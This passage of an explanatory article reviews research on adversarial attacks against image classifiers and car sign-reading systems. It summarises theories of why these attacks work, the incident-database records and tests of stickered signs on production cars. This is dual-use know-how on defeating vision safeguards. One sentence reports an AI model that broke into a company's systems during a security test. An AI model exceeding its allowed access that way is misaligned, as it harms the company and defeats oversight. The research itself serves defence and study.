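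The extra cost of training makes the robust model still harder to justify. Let D be that cost divided by the number of predictions the model makes. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when each error costs more than D/(A·p − z). In the original example, if making the model robust lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, an error must cost at least 222 times D.

Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper protections outside the model. A company can require customers to register before using a service, or retrain its model regularly so that an attack prepared on the old version may stop working. It can also check a random sample of predictions by hand to get an upper estimate of p.

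### The public record of attacks

Raff and colleagues examined eight incidents and experiments that others had presented as "real-world" or practical attacks, to see whether real cases contradicted their argument. Most came from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. They left out ATLAS cases that involved only human effort or had no other detailed documentation, and added some well-known research papers. For each case, they asked whether someone had attacked a real system with malicious intent, and whether an easier method or an ordinary safeguard made the attack pointless.

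| Case | Main reasons it falls short, or what happened |
|---|---|
| Malware altered to pass Cylance's virus detector | Outsiders disclosed the weakness to the company; no confirmed criminal use |
| Exposed data and code of a face recognition service | Outsiders disclosed the exposure; no confirmed attack |
| Evasion of Proofpoint's spam filter | Outsiders disclosed it, and other parts of the filter still worked |
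| Copying a translation service's model | Academic test on one language pair; copying the whole service would take too much work |
| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academic test; the patch attracts attention, and operators could crop it out |
| Added sound to defeat voice recognition | Academic test that needed a known room and a fixed distance |
| Fraud against a Chinese government tax office | Real crime, but ordinary identity checks could have prevented much of it |
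| Alleged copying of Google's search results by Bing | Real dispute, but neither side needed machine learning |

Only the tax fraud combined criminal intent, a machine-learning system and a large loss. The fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check, and obtained $77 million. This was impersonation that could also have deceived a person, rather than a small change that would fool only the software.

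Raff and colleagues sort disclosed weaknesses strictly. They accept that attackers had the ability and a reason to exploit the ones in this group, but nobody had confirmed that they did. A security team would normally fix such a weakness without waiting for someone to exploit it. The review is therefore stronger evidence that confirmed malicious use is rare than that the attacks would not work.

Raff and colleagues also leave room for robust models. In the Cylance case, they call robust machine learning one of the only viable options, because anyone could obtain the product and work out how it made its decisions. They see a similar need after a data theft has exposed a model's details, and advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to assess the risk. The same reasoning could apply to cars, because buyers also obtain the system that reads road signs, but none of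 the eight cases involves a vehicle or a medical image. For hospitals, Raff and colleagues argue that an intruder could alter a patient's record more easily than the image.

ATLAS has since grown to 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) and 42 in February 2026 (insidejob, *MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that contributed more than 20 new case studies and expanded the coverage of language models and AI agents. The total is a poor measure of criminal activity because ATLAS also includes demonstrations by researchers. ATLAS now grades techniques by the strength of the evidence for their use, with "feasible" meaning that a technique has worked in a research setting.

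The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. Its roundup for February to April puts five incidents in a group that includes "adversarial AI operations". The description of that group mentions spam, stolen credentials, unauthorised access and the alleged copying of models, but no altered images or road signs. A later entry, number 1627, concerns an AI model that reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a security test.

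A tracker run by MIT sorts the database's incidents by cause. The share linked to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The second category covers ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, and the number of incidents in it could have risen even though its share fell. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models do the sorting without manual review.

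### Would anyone notice an attack?

People who take the danger seriously reply that registries can list only what someone has recognised and reported. The OECD's monitor listed about 19,565 AI incidents and hazards in early December 2026, but it finds them through news articles. When a car misses a sign with stickers on it, or a classifier mislabels an altered scan, the failure may look like an ordinary mistake, and nobody can report it as an attack unless someone keeps the input and examines it.

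Grosse and colleagues tried to measure this problem by asking participants how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers, on a scale from 1 to 100, centred on 50 and were too widely spread to use. The researchers also warn that the true threat may be greater than their survey suggests, because participants could report only the kinds of access they knew about.

Poor detection could explain the lack of reports, but it isn't evidence that hidden attacks are happening. The phishing study is more informative than the registries on this point because the researchers examined the actual inputs, though only the uncertain ones.

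Even if few attacks have been recorded so far, they may become more common. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security and the accuracy of their models, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option for attackers. They therefore advise companies to plan for robustness in the long term, even where they see no reason to pay for it now.

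## The view that attacks are a symptom of how models learn

Some researchers think a model that misreads a doctored image usually has the same underlying fault as one that misreads an ordinary image, and that the attacker only exposes it. They conclude that developers should make models more reliable in general, whether or not anyone plans to attack them.

Much of the evidence comes from two 2019 papers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues) traced attacks to patterns that models use and people do not see. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues) linked them to the mistakes that models make on images with random noise.

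### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any calculation that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. Take a task with two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if, on average over ordinary images,

y · f(x) > 0,

which means that f tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. The feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every image. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can break or reverse its link with the label.

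Suppose photographs of cats contain a texture that photographs of dogs lack and that is too faint for people to see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use the texture if it helps. An attacker can then change the model's answer by adding the texture to a photograph of a dog, without changing what people see.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns by training an ordinary classifier and using it to build a new training set. They gave each photograph a new label, then added a small perturbation that made the classifier output that label. The whole set seemed wrongly labelled to a person, since a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat".

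They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. In one version they chose the new labels at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was relabelled as a cat. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

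| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new classifier had therefore learned something true about cats from pictures that showed no cats, and the perturbations were the likely source.

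The fixed-rule result is stronger evidence than the random-label result, despite its lower accuracy. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that perturbations can also carry faint traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. Under a fixed rule, the visible content predicts the wrong label, so a classifier that had learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats, and its accuracy would fall below chance.

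This account also suggests why attacks transfer between models. Two models trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that adds or removes one of those patterns can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five types of network on the fixed-rule pictures. Attacks prepared on the original classifier more often fooled the types that learned more from those pictures.

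If brittle, or "non-robust", features in the data cause the weakness, removing them should help. Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust model, and ordinary training on it produced a classifier with some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), using attacks that changed images by up to eight brightness levels out of 255. The classifier got only 2.0% of attacked images right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the cleaned images still contained non-robust features.

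### Errors peculiar to one model

Some adversarial examples seem to have nothing to do with useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained copy only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from a standard attack fooled the copy 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the perturbations that did not transfer, the resulting classifier scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, so it had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

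Nakkiran also showed how such a fault can arise. He generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and mislabelled a tenth of them. A simple classifier could separate the two kinds while resisting very large perturbations. He then trained a deep network until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Perturbations of about 0.5% of the range from black to white changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network resisted attacks if training stopped early.

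Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that faults of this kind exist. Their point had been that fixing these faults would not be enough, because a model without them could still rely on useful patterns that an attacker can alter. They also saw support for their account in the finding that perturbations carrying no useful pattern did not fool other models.

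Crawford and colleagues later measured how common the two types are. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a sizable share of the smallest successful perturbations exploited a blind spot of that one model, while most larger ones altered useful patterns. When the researchers applied the small rotations, crops and colour shifts used in training, the model returned to the correct label for about 86% of the blind-spot perturbations, which were designed not to transfer, while about 95% of standard ones kept their effect.

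An attacker who can't inspect a product's model would therefore gain little from weaknesses unique to that model. They have to rely mainly on patterns that many models share, and a company can't remove those by retraining the same kind of model on the same kind of data.

### Random noise and the nearest error

A model that classifies an image correctly will sometimes misclassify a copy with random noise added. Ford and colleagues used geometry to study how close the nearest error should be to the original image, given how often the model gets noisy copies wrong.

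The answer is exact for a model whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Draw a line from the image straight towards the boundary. Only the part of the noise that lies along this line can carry the image across, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the same as the noise in each single value. If the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance to the boundary is

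d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Just 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. With σ = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23.

A typical noisy copy is much farther from the original than the nearest error is, because the noise changes every value. Its distance is about σ · √n. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this is 0.1 × 388, or about 38.8, which is 167 times the distance to the nearest error. Noise of this strength typically shifts each value by about 25 brightness levels and is easy to see. A change of length 0.23, the distance to the nearest error, would shift each value by less than a sixth of a level if spread evenly over the image.

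As in the linear example, the result depends on the number of values. With only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away from the original, closer than the boundary. If a model's boundary is flat and it fails on one in a hundred noisy copies of a large image, it must also fail on an image that looks identical to the original.

The boundary of a deep network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicted. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the researchers found one at 0.189. They also found an error with a different label at only 0.024, so the prediction for one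 label can miss a much closer error with another.

A theorem about Gaussian noise gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. For any model that misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The theorem covers only the noisy copies and does not guarantee an error close to the clean original.

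On this account, adversarial examples need no explanation beyond the errors that models make on noisy images. As the account predicts, training on noisy images moved the nearest errors farther away, and adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images.

### Features that share internal directions

Researchers have recently looked for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. A network represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A network can store more features than the list has numbers if their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. Activating one feature then slightly activates those that overlap with it, which is called *interference*.

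Interference usually stays low because an ordinary image activates few features at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, activating one of them at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the "cat" reading. Activating all 200 at that strength adds 1.0, which could be as much as a real cat produces.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. They trained toy networks to store up to 100 features in 20 numbers. The networks became more vulnerable as more features overlapped, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it, so they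 could not show that it caused the classifier's vulnerability.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to explain why attacks transfer between networks. The researchers trained pairs of small networks from different random starting points. When the input features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred together in a regular pattern, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. A network with enough room to store every class separately resisted all 1,000 attacks.

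Stevinson and colleagues found weaker evidence in their image classifiers. When ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate on ordinary pictures. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to create the weakness but is not necessary for it. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that a formula for attacking overlapping features does not prove that overlap causes the weakness.

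Superposition is compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features because they are easy to flip and interfere heavily with other features. The network then stores fewer features, which overlap less.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation instead. It studies the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, most of which look like noise to people. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. A set that varies in almost every dimension passes close to every image, including every photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks,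 the more robust ones had smaller sets, though even the best still varied in about 250 dimensions. This correlation doesn't show whether smaller sets make networks more robust or robustness shrinks the sets.

### Do ordinary errors have the same cause?

The accounts above mostly explain errors on altered or noisy images, so the claim that everyday errors have the same cause needs evidence from unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The standard classifier mislabelled 2,140 photographs that the other labelled correctly. Removing fine detail from those photographs led the standard classifier to label 31.8% of them correctly, which suggests that the detail had misled it.

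That is about 680 photographs, or roughly 6% of the standard classifier's 11,927 errors. The test may miss cases, because blurring also removes helpful detail, but it supports a shared cause for only a small part of ordinary errors. Zhang and colleagues also found that after cropping 2% off the edges, about a third of the 2,140 pictures no longer had the problem, while a similar number of other pictures developed it.

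Production cars also misread signs nobody has tampered with. Hyde (2026), in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, reports that the British test centre Thatcham Research found the MG ZS displaying the wrong speed limit one time in four. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found that Tesla's supervised driving system often misreads speed limits and frequently exceeds them.

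For drivers of these cars, unprovoked errors are a more immediate problem than stickers, but such errors are weak evidence that mistakes and attacks share a cause. A car can show the wrong speed limit because its map is out of date or because it read a sign meant for another road, and neither error involves a pattern that people can't see.

### Why average reliability may not be enough

Critics of this view object that an attacker meets errors more often than an ordinary user does, because the attacker looks for them, and that one error may be enough. Salvatore and colleagues studied a standard network that classified 94.78% of ordinary pictures correctly but got none right under attack.

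The flat-boundary formula strengthens the objection. Suppose a developer reduces the error rate under noise of σ = 0.1 from 1% to one in a million, a 10,000-fold reduction. A test on 50,000 noisy copies would then most likely find no errors. Yet the distance an attacker has to cover to reach the nearest error would only roughly double, from 0.23 to about 0.48, and a change of that size would still be far too small to see.

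Gorton and Lewis describe the same gap in terms of training. Ordinary training keeps interference low on average over the training images, but an attacker looks for the combination that makes it as high as possible.

Ford and colleagues accept that resisting random corruption and resisting attacks are different goals, but argue that a model which still fails on randomly corrupted images can't be secure against someone who chooses the corruption. They therefore recommend also testing every proposed defence on noise, blur, fog and similar conditions. Their results show why one kind of test can't replace the other. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 classifier better at handling noise and blur but cut its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. One adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small perturbations without handling noise any better.

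The view also leads to conflicting predictions about robust models. If attacks and everyday errors had entirely the same cause, a more robust model should make fewer everyday errors. But if non-robust features are useful, as Ilyas and colleagues found, a model that gives them up should be less accurate on ordinary images. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the robust classifier corrected 2,140 of the standard one's errors but made 5,002 new ones, which lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Under the cost model of Raff and colleagues, if all errors are weighted equally, that loss would be worth accepting only if more than about 7.5% of inputs were adversarial.

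## Does fooling a sign reader fool the car?

Most published attacks that hide a road sign fail at some point during a car's approach, which supports the sceptics. But making a car detect a sign that isn't there is easier. In simulation, attacks designed around the whole car rather than just its sign reader have also hidden real signs.

### The dispute over detectors

The original stop-sign experiment tested a classifier on pictures cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a whole scene and labels each box. Two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, appear in most of the research on road signs.

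Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that an altered sign would fool a camera in a moving car. They altered pictures of stop signs until the YOLO detector missed the signs, printed the pictures on office paper, and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The sheets were small, so the researchers considered these distances equivalent to a few metres from a real sign.

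At the shorter distance, the most effective attack cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% for unaltered signs to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the same attack had almost no effect because its pattern was too fine, and YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. A coarser pattern, made to fool a sign classifier, worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation works only over a narrow range of distances, which an approaching car soon leaves.

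The researchers also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one case it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. A car that took a running majority vote over its frames would therefore have recognised the sign.

These tests were weak evidence that altered signs could never work. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to lower the detection rate. The attacks also weren't designed to work from changing viewpoints. Lu and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could design a perturbation that worked in most viewing conditions, but they left open whether someone could.

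Three months later, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested the stickered signs from the original experiment on YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and neither was fooled. The paper suggested that this was because a detector has to draw its own box around the sign and can't do so very accurately, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and resized.

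By December, some of the doubters had fooled detectors themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) found that a tiny change could fool a detector in a single photograph, but a pattern had to be large and obvious to work throughout a video. Printed signs needed even larger changes. In videos taken from a passing car, Faster R-CNN detected their most heavily altered sign in 37% of frames and an ordinary sign nearby in 74%. It detected one of their less altered signs in 65% of frames and the ordinary sign beside it in 58%, so that attack failed. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would be, rarely worked.

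Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), who made the original stickers, replied at the end of the month with *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, which showed new stickers designed to fool YOLO. The detector recognised the sign only when the camera was about three to four feet away, too close for a car to respond.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published the full results in 2018 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their early patterns had stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they looked for patterns that worked across many positions, sizes and rotations. They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of stickers that covered part of it, and counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign.

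| Detector and setting | Sign missed with poster | Sign missed with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

They had designed the patterns using YOLO, so the results for Faster R-CNN come from transfer attacks. Outdoors, the stickers lost most of their effect on Faster R-CNN. *ShapeShifter*, another 2018 attack, also fooled Faster R-CNN. A person would probably notice its changes to the stop sign but still recognize the sign.

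These experiments countered the claim that detectors were naturally protected, but they did not show that a car would fail to detect the sign. Eykholt and colleagues began recording about nine metres (30 feet) from the sign. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so it should already be braking at that distance.

Both sides also assumed that a car would act on what it detected in most frames. Lu and colleagues expected most frames to be correct, while Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that their attack hid the sign from YOLO in most frames. Neither group tested a system that had to decide when to brake, and Eykholt and colleagues called the effect on a full control system an important open question.

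### From a missed frame to a missed stop

Wang and colleagues tested this in a 2023 simulation study. They printed altered signs at full size and filmed them as a driver would see them from the road, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they then showed the car a STOP sign and removed it from the detector's output at the measured miss rates.

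The rest of the simulated car consisted of a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and conventional steering and speed controllers. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. It stopped every time, although the five combinations of attack and detector had hidden the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, about 45% on average.

One reason is that the success rates included distances at which the detector also missed ordinary signs. The highest rate, 71.2%, was for a stickered sign tested on the second version of YOLO. This rate is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the detector never found the unaltered sign. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the stickers added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more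 often than the unaltered one.

The other reason is timing. At 30 mph, the car had to pick up the sign by the time it was about 15 metres away. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 62% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in only 10% between 15 and 20, so the tracker picked it up just in time. Hiding the sign again at closer range made no difference, because the car was already stopping.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to work best at distances where the detector can see the sign and the car still has room to stop. The new signs made the car cross the stop line in about 70% of runs on average, with rates from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. The car had therefore seemed safer than it was, partly because the designers of the earlier attacks had aimed for a high average success rate over all distances.

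The results also depended on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test with three published settings for how quickly the tracker confirms and drops an object, and two braking strengths. Across these settings, the unimproved attack succeeded in 18% of runs on average and the redesigned one in 98%. The unimproved attack never worked when the car could brake hard, but it worked in up to half of the runs when the car braked gently, because a car that needs more room to stop has to detect the sign from farther away.

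Hiding a person was easier than hiding a sign. A published attack that uses a printed T-shirt made the simulated car hit a pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and in about 82% after the researchers improved the attack. The finding that component-level attacks have no effect on the car therefore applies to the STOP-sign attacks under the main settings, not to every published hiding attack.

All of these attacks were white-box, the simulated car had only a camera, and Wang and colleagues did not test a real car.

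### Thirty attacks on four production cars

The stickered STOP sign that one of four cars failed to show comes from a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, who tested real cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years that they had borrowed or rented. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five possible models, including one they had not tested, and called the cars C1 to C4. C1 displayed STOP signs, C3 and C4 displayed speed limits, and C2 displayed both.

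They chose three hiding attacks whose inventors had shown them transferring between research models in physical tests. The first was the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The second came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which tested stickers on a purchased stop sign against YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The third was the 2022 attack by Jia, Lu and colleagues, who had reported success against a production car.

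None of the attacks' designers had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the designers. On the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks hid the sign at least about as often as the originals. Wang and colleagues prepared each attack on two surrogate models, one version of YOLO and one of Faster R-CNN, and made altered versions of a STOP sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

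There were five pairings of a car with a sign it could read. With three attacks and two surrogates, this made 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each three times. They drove towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a STOP sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The speed limit test used the moment of passing because the cars that read speed limits wait until then to show the new one.

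Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs. Both successful attacks targeted C2's reading of the STOP sign.

| Car and sign | Attacks that always worked | Attacks that never worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1, STOP | 0 | 6 |
| C2, STOP | 2 | 4 |
| C2, 25 mph | 0 | 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | 0 | 6 |
| C4, 25 mph | 0 | 6 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for the transfer tests in the original papers, but the studies measured success differently. The 18.9% for the sticker attack, for example, is the share of outdoor frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted complete drives.

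The published transfer rates also did not predict which attacks would work on a car, so a manufacturer could not have used them to decide which attacks to guard against. The sticker attack had the lowest published rate of the three and produced one of the two successes. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest, 89.8%, and failed against all four cars.

The overall success rate of 6.67% depends on the mix of tests. Attacks on STOP signs worked in two of 12 combinations, and attacks on speed limit signs worked in none of 18. For C2's STOP-sign function alone, the rate was one in three. The overall rate is therefore little use to an owner of that car, and an attacker would need only one method that works.

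Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that succeeds in half of all drives has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues reply that the three runs of each combination always gave the same result, and that the car had several chances to read the sign in each run. They limited the number of runs because changing the signs and circling back took more than two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a longer session.

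Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, they added up the sales of all five brands on their list, including the one they did not test, and assumed that one model represented its whole brand. Without the untested brand, the share would be between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand was left untested.

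The tests measured what the car displayed, not whether it braked. The researchers ran them at one site, in bright sunlight and at one very low speed. They told the makers of all four cars about the results.

### Cars that remember a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars stored the signs they had read. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Even after the longest wait, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as though the sign were still there, but C1 did not. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorization*.

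Such a memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, and a short calculation shows by how much.

Suppose that an approach contains m moments, each just long enough for the car to read and store a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each moment with probability x. If the moments are independent, a hiding attack succeeds at all of them with probability

x · x · … · x = xᵐ.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every moment. The probability of failing at one moment is 1 − x, and the probability of failing at all of them is (1 − x)ᵐ. It therefore succeeds with probability

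1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding attacks succeed 3.1% of the time and appearing attacks 96.9%. Averaging over frames would score both at 50%.

| Moments, m | Hiding, x = 0.5 | Appearing, x = 0.5 | Hiding, x = 0.9 | Appearing, x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 59.0% | 41.0% |

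To succeed in half of all approaches with five moments, a hiding attack needs a success rate of 87% at each moment, while an appearing attack needs only 13%. Wang and colleagues prove that hiding is never easier than appearing when x, the success rate at each moment, is the same for both. If x is constant over m moments, the hiding attack's chance of success is xᵐ, which is at most x because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't make a probability larger. For the same reason, the appearing attack's chance of failure, (1 − x)ᵐ, is at most 1 − x, so its chance of success is at least x.

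The number of moments depends on the car's speed. If the car can read the sign over a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to store a reading, then

m = d / (v · t).

If a sign is readable from 30 metres and a car needs one second to read it, the approach contains about 2.2 moments at 30 mph and about 13.4 at 5 mph. A hiding attack with x = 0.9 would succeed in 79% of approaches at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. The low speed of the car-park tests therefore made the attacks less likely to succeed, and the same signs might stay hidden more often at road speeds.

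Like camera frames, real moments are not independent. In the extreme case, where an attack works either at every moment or at none, both attacks succeed with probability x regardless of the number of moments. With partial dependence of this kind, the true success rate lies between xᵐ and x for hiding, and between x and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for appearing. So the formulas give the largest effect that memory is likely to have.

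An attack's success rate also changes with distance, so x needs a separate value for each moment. The hiding formula becomes the product of these values, which is zero if there is any moment at which the attack always fails. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but it would never succeed as a hiding attack and would always succeed as an appearing attack.

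### Published attacks under the new formulas

Wang and colleagues used the formulas to rescore the three hiding attacks. They measured the success of printed STOP signs in six distance bands between 0 and 30 metres. With n bands and a success rate fᵢ in band i, each band stands for m/n moments, and the hiding score is

f₁^(m/n) · f₂^(m/n) · … · fₙ^(m/n).

They calculated this score for speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and for storage times from 0.05 to one second, then averaged the results. They did this first for the detector each attack was designed to fool, then for six other detectors.

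| Hiding attack | Intended detector, average of bands | Intended detector, rescored | Other detectors, average of bands | Other detectors, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues lost the most of its original score because its success varied widely with distance. It hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres. The attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* hid the sign in at least 56.6% of frames in every distance band, and it kept about half of its original score.

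The exact scores depend heavily on the storage time, which only the manufacturers know. Wang and colleagues showed that one second is enough but did not test shorter times. For the sticker attack at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs one second and about 2% if it needs half a second. Scores as precise as 6.6% are therefore averages over assumptions about the car. The direction of the change is more certain, because an uneven hiding attack scores lower against any car that stores a single good reading.

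Rescoring reversed the ranking of the hiding and appearing attacks in *Seeing isn't Believing*. In the white-box test, the hiding attack's frame-by-frame success rate was about three times the appearing attack's. After rescoring, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the six other detectors, the appearing attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

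The new scores also change which improvements to an attack are worth making. One published refinement raised the average success rate of an appearing attack by 22 percentage points. Under the new formula, the attack's score rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because even the simpler version almost always produced one false reading.

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so their figures for appearing attacks are predictions. Ma and colleagues later made pictures that worked as false signs on two production brands, a result consistent with the prediction that appearing attacks are a practical problem. For a car with a memory, then, the evidence of serious danger is stronger for false signs than for hidden ones.

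Neither formula covers an attack that makes a car read one sign as another, as the original stickers were meant to do. The result would depend on how the car handles conflicting readings. If it keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work at close range. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

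### How much does the memory explain?

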